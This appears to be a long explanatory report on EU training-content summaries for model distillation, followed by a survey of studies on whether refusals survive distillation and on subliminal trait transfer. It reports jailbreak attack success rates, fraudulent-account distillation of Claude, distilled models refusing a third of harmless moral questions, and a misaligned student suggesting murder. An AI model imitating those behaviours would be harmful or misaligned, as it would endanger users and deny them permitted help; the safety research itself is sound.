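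The "synthetic data" field is more relevant because it covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model, in particular through model distillation", as well as training on another model's feedback during reinforcement learning. The developer has to name the models that generated the data if they are on the market, but only has to describe other models, including its own unreleased ones. A teacher like Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released, could therefore remain unnamed.

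The field excludes models that only clean or enrich data, so a developer that uses a model to convert PDF files into clean text probably doesn't have to name it.

The Commission included distillation for commercial reasons. Its notice explains that companies may want to know whether others have used their models for training, and that this information may help them avoid depending on one supplier. The summary as a whole is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. The Commission did not design it to show whether a small model inherited its behaviour from a larger one.

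### What developers have filed

The table compares six summaries: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the smallest Ministral 3 model, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Google's summary of the same title for Gemma 4.

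| Model | On the EU market | Date of summary | Model dependencies | Named generators of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | None | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | None | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | "Not applicable" | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | November 2025 | 2 July 2026 | Later members "based on" Gemini 3 Pro | "Gemini 3 family" |
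| Gemma 4 family | April 2026 | 31 July 2026 | Later members "based on" Gemma 4 | "Gemini 3 family" |
| Ministral 3 3B | December 2025 | 31 July 2026 | Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3 |

Four of these are first versions dated at least three months after the model's release, in the last weeks before the AI Office could impose fines. (Mistral's own document gives the year as 2025, before the model existed, which is presumably a typing error.)

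OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra shows that a model named in this field isn't necessarily a larger or stronger teacher. Astra was OpenAI's most capable model at its release, and all three models that OpenAI names are older. They may have written practice problems or graded answers. GPT-5.6, one of the three, came in three sizes (Sol, Terra and Luna), and OpenAI doesn't specify which it used. OpenAI's list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete, and OpenAI adds that it used specialised internal and third-party models.

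In the field for names, Anthropic names no model on the market and lists only three types: speech-to-text, large language and vision-language models. It also says that unreleased Anthropic models generated some of the data. Those could be larger than Opus 5, but they could equally be small models built for one task, or early versions of models that Anthropic later sold.

Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family covers at least eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash, and lists "the externally available Gemini 3 family" as the source of synthetic data for all of them. Taken literally, this can't describe the original training of Gemini 3 Pro, because no Gemini 3 model was available before it. It fits the later models better, so at least one of them was probably trained on text from an earlier one. The summary doesn't identify which models were involved. Gemini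 3 Pro could have generated training data for Flash, Flash could have generated it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or both.

The Gemma 4 summary lists Gemini 3 models as a source of the model's synthetic data, while Google's technical report on Gemma 4 doesn't mention distillation. Gemma 4 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which is consistent with the summary. This is the best public evidence that larger Google models helped to train Gemma 4, but it isn't conclusive. The Gemini 3 family also includes small models, and Google used exactly the same sentence for the Gemini 3 Pro family, so the wording may be standard.

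Mistral's answers are the clearest. The company names Mistral Small 3.1 both as the model it modified and as a generator of synthetic data, which matches its published account of pruning and distillation. However, it ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, while its technical report gives 1 to 3 trillion for the Ministral 3 models. It may have counted the text used to train Mistral Small, whose weights the Ministral 3 models inherited, or it may have ticked the wrong box.

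### GPT-5.6 Luna and the missing summaries

A larger model is most likely to be named as a teacher in the summary for its smaller sibling. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has assessed it. The lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) classes Luna as a new model instead of a fine-tuned one but does not record which models OpenAI named as generators, so it is still unclear whether the summary names a larger sibling. The "new model" label doesn't settle the matter, because the lab gives the same label to Ministral 3 3B, which Mistral cut from a larger model. If OpenAI wrote only "GPT-5.6" in Luna's summary, as it did in Astra's, readers could not tell whether it meant Sol, Terra or Luna itself.

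The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports a summary for OpenAI's Luna but none for Sol or Terra. The lab's researchers wonder why OpenAI would publish only Luna's, and suggest that Sol might not need a separate summary if Luna were its base model. That would be unusual, since developers normally derive the small model from the large one. If Luna was instead derived from Sol, the Commission would want Luna's summary to refer to Sol's, which may not exist.

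The AI Accountability Lab has since found many more documents. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have one. Those 46 include Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-6 Luna is on none of the lab's lists. The lab calls the count of missing summaries preliminary, and the number depends on how one reads the rules. For example, it includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though Google names that model in its summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family.

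The Commission allows one summary for several models only if the content would be identical for each. If Pro taught Flash, accurate answers would list Pro as a generator for Flash but not for Pro itself. Google avoids the problem by naming only the family. The lab objects to joint summaries because they hide differences in training, and notes that Anthropic and Mistral publish separate ones.

### How the lab grades the summaries

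*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a grading method with 242 metrics, 28 of them for synthetic data and other sources. The method gives each summary one score for transparency, based on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and another for usefulness, based on accessibility and comprehension. When Blankvoort and colleagues first applied it in January 2026, they could find only five summaries.

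Luna's summary scored 67.8% for transparency (C+) and 47.5% for usefulness (D+). Claude Haiku 5.5's summary got the same grades, and Claude Opus 5's got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* criticises Anthropic for not listing the models that generated its synthetic data.

These grades are a poor guide to whether a model had a teacher. In the section for synthetic and other data, the AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) gives Mistral zero for usefulness, while OpenAI scored 70.7% for Luna. Yet Mistral named two larger models, which is what a reader interested in distillation would want to know. The grading method rewards detailed, easily understood answers, and its main purpose is to help people enforce their rights over training data.

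### What even a complete summary would leave out

Developers don't have to disclose how much of the training data came from each generator. The notice includes a promise to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". On the form, developers report the total amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its R1 students would fall in the same band as a pre-training run with two thousand times as many tokens.

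The summary also combines all stages of training. Suppose one developer has a large model write 10,000 sample conversations to give its small model a consistent tone, and another trains its small model on billions of tokens of a large model's reasoning. If the large model is on the market, both developers can answer the synthetic data question with just the model's name. The form also has no field for the loss function, so readers can't tell whether a developer used forward KL, reverse KL, or ordinary fine-tuning on text.

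It is also unclear whether a developer must disclose a teacher that supplies only probabilities. A next-token distribution is an output in the ordinary sense, and the field covers training on outputs. But developers then have to name the models that generated the synthetic data, and a developer that ran its teacher over public web pages could argue that the teacher generated no data, only predictions about text that people had written. Mistral may have read the requirement more broadly, since it lists Mistral Small 3.1, which taught Ministral 3 through its probabilities, as a generator. But Mistral Small may also have written text for the training data, so we can't tell from the listing alone how Mistral interpreted the requirement.

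On-policy distillation raises the same problem, because the student writes the text. The form mentions AI feedback, which suggests that the teacher belongs in the summary, but a developer who took the question about who generated the data literally would name the student.

### What outsiders can infer

People outside the companies also look for clues in how the models behave and how developers sell them. Price is the most visible clue, and a low one may suggest that a small model was made cheaply from a large one. The University of Florida's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists an early price of $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Fruition's digest of AI news reports that OpenAI soon cut Luna's price by 80%, which would bring it to $0.20 and $1.20, and that OpenAI had used Sol to reduce its serving costs by 20%. Cheaper serving probably explains part of the cut and competition some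 of the rest, and neither is related to how OpenAI trained Luna.

Speed is slightly better evidence about size. To write each token for a single user, the hardware has to read every weight in use from memory. If a model uses 20 billion parameters per token, stored at one byte each, and the hardware reads 4 terabytes a second, it can write at most 200 tokens a second. Hardware that reads twice as fast would double that limit, but so would a model half the size. Developers can also sell one model at two speeds. Fruition describes a "Fast" version of Sol that responds up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Even a reliable estimate of a model's size would not show whether it had a teacher, because developers can train small models without one.

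A shared tokenizer makes distillation between models in the same family easier, but developers also have other good reasons to use one, such as preparing their training text only once and charging for the same units across the family. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of distilled small models share a tokenizer with a larger sibling, as do 95% of small models trained without a teacher. Finding a shared tokenizer would then raise the estimated probability of distillation from 50% to only 51%.

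Release dates are hard to interpret because developers can use a model internally long before they sell it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI previewed Sol, Terra and Luna together. OpenAI may have finished Sol first and then distilled it into the other two, or it could have trained all three separately on the same data and held back the early ones for a joint launch. A small model released before its larger sibling could still have been distilled from it, as Llama 4 Maverick was.

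Similar outputs seem to be the most direct evidence of distillation, because a student often picks up its teacher's phrasing and mistakes. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared correct answers. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be wrong on about 40 questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 13. A researcher who found 90 such matches could rule out coincidence. But some questions are hard for every model, and some wrong options are tempting, so the researcher would also need to compare models from different developers. If unrelated models had 60 matches, the researcher would still need to explain the other 30.

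A teacher could explain those 30, but so could shared training data. OpenAI gives a single description of the data for Sol and Luna, and models in the same family may also learn from the same human trainers and reward models. Shared training can have a strong effect. The two DeepSeek students that Li, Zuo and colleagues compared made much the same predictions, although neither had taught the other. Only the developer could tell the two explanations apart, by training the small model on the same data without the teacher.

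A shared tokenizer, similar release dates and similar answers are not much stronger evidence of distillation together than separately, because they have a common cause. A company that builds several models with the same staff, data and equipment will tend to produce models with all three features, whether or not it uses distillation. Anthropic's general statement that frontier labs routinely distil their own models is better evidence than any of these clues.

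### Why developers disclose so little

Competition is the most obvious reason. A training recipe that makes a cheap model nearly as good as an expensive one is valuable, and a rival could save months of experiments by learning which teacher worked, at what stage and with how much data. Naming a teacher can also reveal that an unreleased model exists. The Commission accepts that training details can be commercially sensitive, and designed the form to protect trade secrets.

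Developers also worry about adversarial distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about twenty times as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models, though many of the exchanges may have been useless for training. Developers have responded by blocking accounts and hiding their models' full reasoning traces, often showing customers a summary instead. In OpenAI's experiment, student models learned less from summaries than from full traces.

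This is a good reason to keep a model's raw reasoning private, but a much weaker reason to refuse to name its teacher. Copying Claude Haiku requires a large number of its answers, and learning that Opus or Sonnet had taught it would not provide them. A detailed recipe could help a copier train a better student, but it would help an honest competitor just as much. Mistral and Alibaba have named the teachers of some of their small models, though they risked less by doing so because anyone can download those models.

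Secrecy also makes outside safety research harder. Suppose researchers find the same unusual flaw in a large Claude model and a small one. The flaw may have passed from the large model to the small one through distillation, in which case the developer should check the large model's other students. Or both models may have learned it from the same documents, in which case the developer should look for the problem in its data. Researchers who don't know which models taught which can't tell these cases apart. They can run controlled experiments on models they download and train themselves, but those models are usually smaller, and commercial developers may use different methods.

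Developers could fix most of this without publishing their recipes. They could name the teacher, the stage of training and the type of signal, while keeping the data, the quantities and the exact loss private. They could also give the details confidentially to regulators or approved researchers. Blankvoort and colleagues note that companies will meet most of the AI Act's requirements through confidential documents, so the AI Office may learn more than the public. That would help with enforcement, but independent researchers would still not know which pairs of models to compare.

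## Do refusals and other safety training survive distillation?

Refusals often don't survive distillation unless the developer works to preserve them. Even when every training example is harmless, a student can end up less likely to refuse harmful requests than its teacher, or than it was before training. But developers can also use distillation to teach refusals, and some of the best results come from training students on text they generated themselves.

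### How a student ends up without a refusal

Models usually learn to refuse in post-training, from examples of good refusals or from reinforcement learning that rewards harmless answers. A distillation loss compares the student with the teacher only on the training text. If that text is all mathematics and code, the loss does not depend on how the teacher responds to a request for help making a poison. The student may still pick up some caution as a side effect, because the same weights produce all its answers.

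Distillation can also weaken refusals the student already has, as a side effect. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen3 model's next-token distributions with and without a safety instruction in its prompt. On 500 harmful requests, the distributions differed most in the first 10 tokens, especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Here".

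Suppose a student must start its answer to a harmful request with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the logit for "Sorry" is 2 higher than the logit for "Sure". The student refuses 88% of the time. Training on thousands of helpful answers to harmless requests then raises the logit for "Sure". If that logit rises on harmful requests too, say by 3, the student refuses 27% of the time.

A distilled model may fail to refuse harmful requests because its training prompts included none, because training overwrote its existing refusals, or because it lacks the capacity to learn its teacher's judgement. Different tests help identify each cause.

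| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prompts | Add harmful requests and the teacher's refusals to the data | A student that never refused learns to |
| Overwritten refusals | Test the student before and after training on harmless data | It refuses less afterwards |
| Limited capacity | Train small and large students from the same family on the same refusals | Only the large ones learn, whatever the source of the refusals |

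Training the same student on the same text without a teacher would also show whether the teacher or the text caused the damage. None of the studies below includes all these tests, but together they cover most of them.

Most of the evidence comes from downloadable student models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, often with teachers from other families, so it applies only indirectly to distillation within a frontier family. A frontier developer can distil a small model before giving it safety training, so distillation may have few refusals to overwrite. The developer also has the data and reward models it used in the teacher's safety training.

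### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek's student models missed much of the safety training given to their teacher, R1. For R1, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, and the students were not trained in that round.

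*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six students on a Chinese safety benchmark and compared each with an instruction-tuned model, one already trained to follow requests and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. The first task was to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions, and the second was to respond to risky questions. All figures are percentages.

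| Student | Risks identified, instruction-tuned | Risks identified, distilled | Harmful answers, instruction-tuned | Harmful answers, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 | 54.4 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 | 66.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 | 76.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 | 81.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 | 82.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

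Four of the six distilled models were worse at identifying risks, and all six were worse at identifying discrimination. But four of the six gave fewer harmful answers.

DeepSeek's model card lists an instruction-tuned starting point only for the 70-billion-parameter student, although Zhang, Lei and colleagues treat the instruction-tuned models as the students' starting points. The other five students started from pre-trained models without the instruction-tuned models' safety training, so their results can't show that distillation overwrote it. Only the 70-billion-parameter student allows a before-and-after comparison, and its results are mixed. After distillation, it identified fewer risks than its starting model, but it refused slightly more often (55.1% against 52.5%) and gave half as many harmful answers.

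*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion, that a distilled R1 model was less safe than the safety-trained model it came from. That assessment also used attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), and a student that refuses plain requests may still fail under attack.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by about 18 percentage points, without a notable loss of reasoning ability. In *RealSafe-R1*, the original teacher, R1, wrote 15,000 reasoning traces under explicit instructions to refuse where appropriate, and the distilled models trained on them. The gain in refusals in the first study suggests that missing examples were a bigger problem than limited capacity, since the same networks learned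 to refuse once they had suitable data.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The clearest evidence that distillation can overwrite safety training comes from pairs of models within one family. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) used Llama, Gemma and Qwen teachers with 7 to 9 billion parameters and students with 2 to 3 billion. The students had already had safety training. They then trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, with equal weight on the written answer and the teacher's probabilities.

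The study also trained some students with a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and others on plain text. All of them used the template during testing. The table gives attack success rates, the percentage of harmful requests that the student answered.

| Student | Test | Before | Chat template, no teacher | Chat template, distilled | Plain text, distilled |
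|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

Every student became less safe after distillation with the chat template. For Qwen, training on the same text without a teacher reduced safety about as much, so the teacher was not the main cause. The same is true of Gemma on SORRY-Bench. On HarmBench, however, the Llama and Gemma students did worse with a teacher than without one, even though the teacher came from the same family and had its own safety training.

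Students trained on plain text kept more of their refusals but improved less at following instructions. Training in one format probably carries over only partly to another, which would limit both the gain in instruction following and the loss of refusals. Budathoki and colleagues argue that weaker instruction following can't fully explain the lower attack rates. They also found that the students' internal representation of refusal changed less when they were trained on plain text.

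The combination of the teacher's and student's templates seems to matter more than the student's alone, although the paper concludes that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. When only the student used the chat template, Llama's attack rate on HarmBench was 13.4% and Gemma's on SORRY-Bench was 18.3%, both close to the starting rate. Attack rates rose most when both models used it, as they normally would in a commercial family.

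These pairs resemble frontier siblings more closely than the pairs in most of the other experiments. But training updated only a small set of weights added to each student, and the students received no further safety training, which a developer would normally provide before selling a model.

### Privacy and bias

Distillation can improve one safety behaviour and damage another. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared distilled reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. In the privacy test, they put five people's personal details in the prompt and then asked the model for them. Some prompts also included examples of refusing or revealing such details. The table gives averages in percent.

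| Behaviour | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals personal details after examples of refusal | 22.36 | 5.12 |
| Reveals personal details after examples of disclosure | 96.53 | 49.70 |
| Reveals personal details, no examples | 86.30 | 81.47 |
| Gives stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91 | 10.50 |
| Gives stereotyped answers, instructions that encourage bias | 1.82 | 8.75 |
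| Refuses harmless moral questions | 0.52 | 32.00 |
| Declines questions about events after its training | 24.52 | 8.15 |

The distilled models protected personal details better but gave stereotyped answers about twice as often under neutral instructions. They also refused almost a third of harmless moral questions, yet rarely declined to answer questions about events they could not have known about.

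Distillation also did better on privacy than supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. With examples of refusal in the prompt, the fine-tuned models still revealed personal details 82.72% of the time. But the groups also differ in their data and starting models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. One of the fine-tuned models, s1.1, also learned from R1's written reasoning, so it is a distilled model too under the definition used here. DeepScaleR, in the reinforcement learning group, began as DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student.

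Kini and colleagues suggest that the distilled models may have inherited or amplified their teacher's biases. Checking this would require running the same stereotyping test on the teacher and on the student's actual starting model. The baseline for DeepSeek's smallest student was an instruction-tuned general Qwen model, but the student started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

The study also proposes the KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model as a warning sign. On toxicity prompts, the smallest distilled student had a divergence of 357, slightly above the 346 for DeepScaleR. Yet distilled models were less toxic on average than those trained with reinforcement learning, at 20.28% against 31.37%. A large divergence shows that a model's answers have changed, but not whether they have become more harmful. The models in the study had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

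### When a safe teacher makes its students less safe

Including refusals in the training data doesn't guarantee that the student will learn to refuse. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three students on its answers, then tested them on 3,150 other prompts. The teacher answered 3.1% of these test prompts unsafely.

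| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The Gemma and Qwen students became less safe, and repeated runs confirmed this. The Llama student also scored as less safe, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

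About a third of the teacher's answers were what the paper calls boundary refusals, which engage with a sensitive request without helping anyone cause harm. Examples include a careful discussion of a controversial historical event and a safe response to a dangerous role-play. A student may learn to engage with such requests without learning where the teacher stops. Removing these answers from the training data made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally. Gemma's rate of unsafe answers was about 45% lower than after training on all the answers, but still more than twice its original rate.

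The training data consisted of jailbreak prompts, so a lack of harmful prompts can't explain this result. Size alone doesn't explain it either, since training on all the answers also raised the rate by 6.8 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but by only 0.9 for the similarly sized Qwen3 14B. The damage seems to depend more on the model family and the kind of answer. The new training probably also overwrote some earlier training, since all three students got worse at school mathematics, even when trained only on simple refusals.

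*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar problem in reasoning traces. Students trained on R1's safe responses still produced harmful ones, partly because of "weak vacillation", meaning reasoning that wavers over whether to comply. Such traces are not harmful in themselves, so a safety classifier checking the training data can easily miss them.

Access to the teacher's logits may not solve the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite an anonymous paper, then under review, which found that distilling on logits did more damage than distilling on text. This matters for models in the same family because their developers have access to the logits, but the report is second-hand.

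### Teaching students to reason about safety

A developer can also try to teach the student the reasoning behind a refusal. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes a reasoning trace and an answer. A filter removes unsafe answers. The student then trains on the remaining examples without the policy text, so it must learn to apply the policy from memory.

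Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested how well safety training transfers from teacher to student, using seven teachers and six students. The larger teachers wrote fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer. Some strong teachers worked poorly with particular students.

Learning from a small teacher can also reduce a student's general performance, which fell by 48% to 57% when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher. A developer choosing a teacher for its refusals therefore also has to check what else the student learns from it.

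Students often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same request. For many requests where a student's first answer was unsafe, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. The unsafe answers were also closer than the safe ones to the predictions of the student's original model, which Pathmanathan and Huang take as evidence that the old behaviour survived the new training. The result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a long, reasoned refusal would differ from the original model's usual output anyway.

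When the students generated eight answers and the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's was chosen, attack success rates fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. These students had evidently learned some safe behaviour that a single answer did not reliably show, so a lack of capacity does not fully explain their failures.

### Safety data written by the student

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that the student should write its own safety data. They add an instruction to each harmful request, saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. The student writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and a separate safety model discards unsafe results. For harmless requests, the student answers normally. It then trains on the accepted answers without the added instruction, so that it learns to refuse without being told to.

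The mathematical case concerns how much the training changes the student. Let *p* be the student's original distribution over complete answers, and α the probability that one of its answers passes the safety filter. Let *r* be any distribution that contains only passing answers, such as a filtered teacher's. Then

KL(r‖p) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺)

where p⁺ is the student's own distribution restricted to passing answers. The second term is zero only when *r* equals p⁺, so the student's own safe answers require the smallest possible change. If half of its answers pass, that minimum is 0.69.

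The guarantee is exact only for harmless requests, because the added instruction changes which refusals the student tends to write. A small change may not be enough to make the student safe, but it should do less damage to the student's other abilities.

The next table compares this method with SafeChain and STAR-1, two safety datasets from larger teachers. The score averages three harmful-answer rates and the rate at which the student refuses harmless requests, so lower is better.

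| Student | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2 | 45.3 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.6 | 31.6 | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.6 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 | 33.7 | 13.6 | 19.1 |

ThinkSafe had the best safety score for six of the seven students in the study. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student was safer after STAR-1, but it scored 64.5 on reasoning, compared with 67.6 after ThinkSafe. SafeChain made the two larger Qwen students less safe.

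The added instruction was essential. In a version without it, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the student answers safely half the time would have only a 3% chance of being kept, so the data would mostly contain requests the student already handled well. This version left Qwen3 8B slightly less safe than before, with a score of 21.3.

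Larger teachers from the same family did not consistently give a better balance between safety and reasoning. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student improved on both when taught by its 8-billion-parameter sibling, but the student's own data improved reasoning more for each point of safety gained. This is some of the most direct evidence on distillation between siblings, though it covers only two small students.

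The method depends on the student already knowing something about what is harmful, usually from earlier safety training, so it might not work on a small model fresh from pre-training. A frontier developer might sensibly use a larger model to teach the student the basic policy first, then use the student's own answers to restore or strengthen its refusals.

### Does on-policy training preserve safety better?

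ThinkSafe uses text that the student wrote before training started. In on-policy training, the student keeps writing new answers as it changes. Fu and colleagues tested whether on-policy training helps, using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. The copy has an extra instruction that favours refusal on harmful requests and helpfulness on harmless ones, and it scores the student's text token by token.

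They compared the methods on five Qwen and DeepSeek students, using prompts from the same collection. The averages below come from their results for each model, and higher is better in both columns.

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Larger teacher's text | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Student's own text, written beforehand | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| On-policy | 89.7 | 67.9 |

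On-policy training gave the best safety score with almost no loss of reasoning ability. It lowered the smallest Qwen model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 83.2% to 4.4%, so a model with 0.6 billion parameters can learn to refuse most plainly harmful requests. Small size may still limit a model's performance on harder judgements.

But the last two rows differ in more than the source of the text. The on-policy method also used the teacher's full distribution and an instruction chosen from 30 candidates based on how often it turned unsafe answers into safe ones. Students trained with more effective instructions were safer, so the choice of instruction may explain part of the improvement.

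Lee and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they made a similar comparison on Qwen3 0.6B. On-policy training scored 28.9 for safety, where lower is better, and their own method scored 29.7. On-policy training did better on reasoning, 45.7 against 44.0, but took 37 hours, compared with 3 for their method. When they matched the original model's full distribution on harmless prompts, their method improved to 26.4 for safety and 45.5 for reasoning, with little extra time.

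On-policy methods that need less computation train mainly on the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) updated the student on only about 2% of tokens and halved the computation for generating text. This gave better safety and reasoning than training on every token, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. *PolicyAlign* (2026) used a written safety policy to guide self-distillation, and its student still answered 88.8% of harmless requests that looked unsafe, more than students trained with other methods.

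On-policy training protects better against some attacks than others. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, it worked best when the attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, which fits their finding that the first tokens matter most. Against an attacker that kept revising its prompt, three of the five students did worse with on-policy training than with ThinkSafe.

A student's refusals also have to survive later fine-tuning, including by customers. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that had learned safety from rewritten web pages and refusals during pre-training, instead of only in post-training. They distilled it into a standard model of the same size (1.7 billion parameters), then fine-tuned the student on harmless school mathematics. The table gives average attack success rates.

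| Training | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| On-policy, teacher with safety post-training | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Off-policy, teacher with safety pre-training | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| On-policy, teacher with safety pre-training | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| The safety-pretrained teacher, after post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Before the mathematics training, the on-policy and off-policy students of the safety-pretrained teacher looked almost equally safe, so testing them only at that point would have missed the difference. On-policy training helped only with this teacher, so both the method and the source of the teacher's safety mattered. The two methods used different directions of KL divergence, which may account for some of the difference.

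The approach also worked, but less well, with larger Llama students of 3 and 8 billion parameters. After mathematics training, their attack rates were about 12%, compared with 19% and 17% after ordinary safety post-training. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the advantage disappeared when harmful examples made up 20% or more of the later fine-tuning data, although the teacher remained much safer.

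## Can a student gain or lose traits that its training data do not show?

A student can pick up a teacher's preference from text that never mentions it, most reliably when the two models started from the same weights. A student can also lack knowledge that its teacher still has but no longer shows in its outputs.

### The number-sequence experiment

In a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues described students gaining traits that their training data do not show, and named the effect subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student then named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with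 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Training on computer code written by the teacher had the same effect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran the experiment on downloadable models in four steps:

1. The teacher gets a system prompt (a standing instruction) such as "You love cats". It then continues sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
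2. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers collect 10,000 answers that pass.
3. The student trains on these answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

The main control, a teacher with no favourite animal, shows that training on numbers does not by itself make a model name owls as its favourite. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the answers of a smaller teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, the transfer fell sharply, so the order of the numbers mattered. A Qwen student did not pick up the preference from GPT-4.1's numbers, so the sequences do not encode owls in a way that any language model would learn.

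In another version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations from the teacher's sequences, but the student still became harmful. Live Science took the title of its article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, from the student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband. Neither Live Science nor Nature Asia reports how often the student gave harmful answers.

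### Why shared starting weights matter

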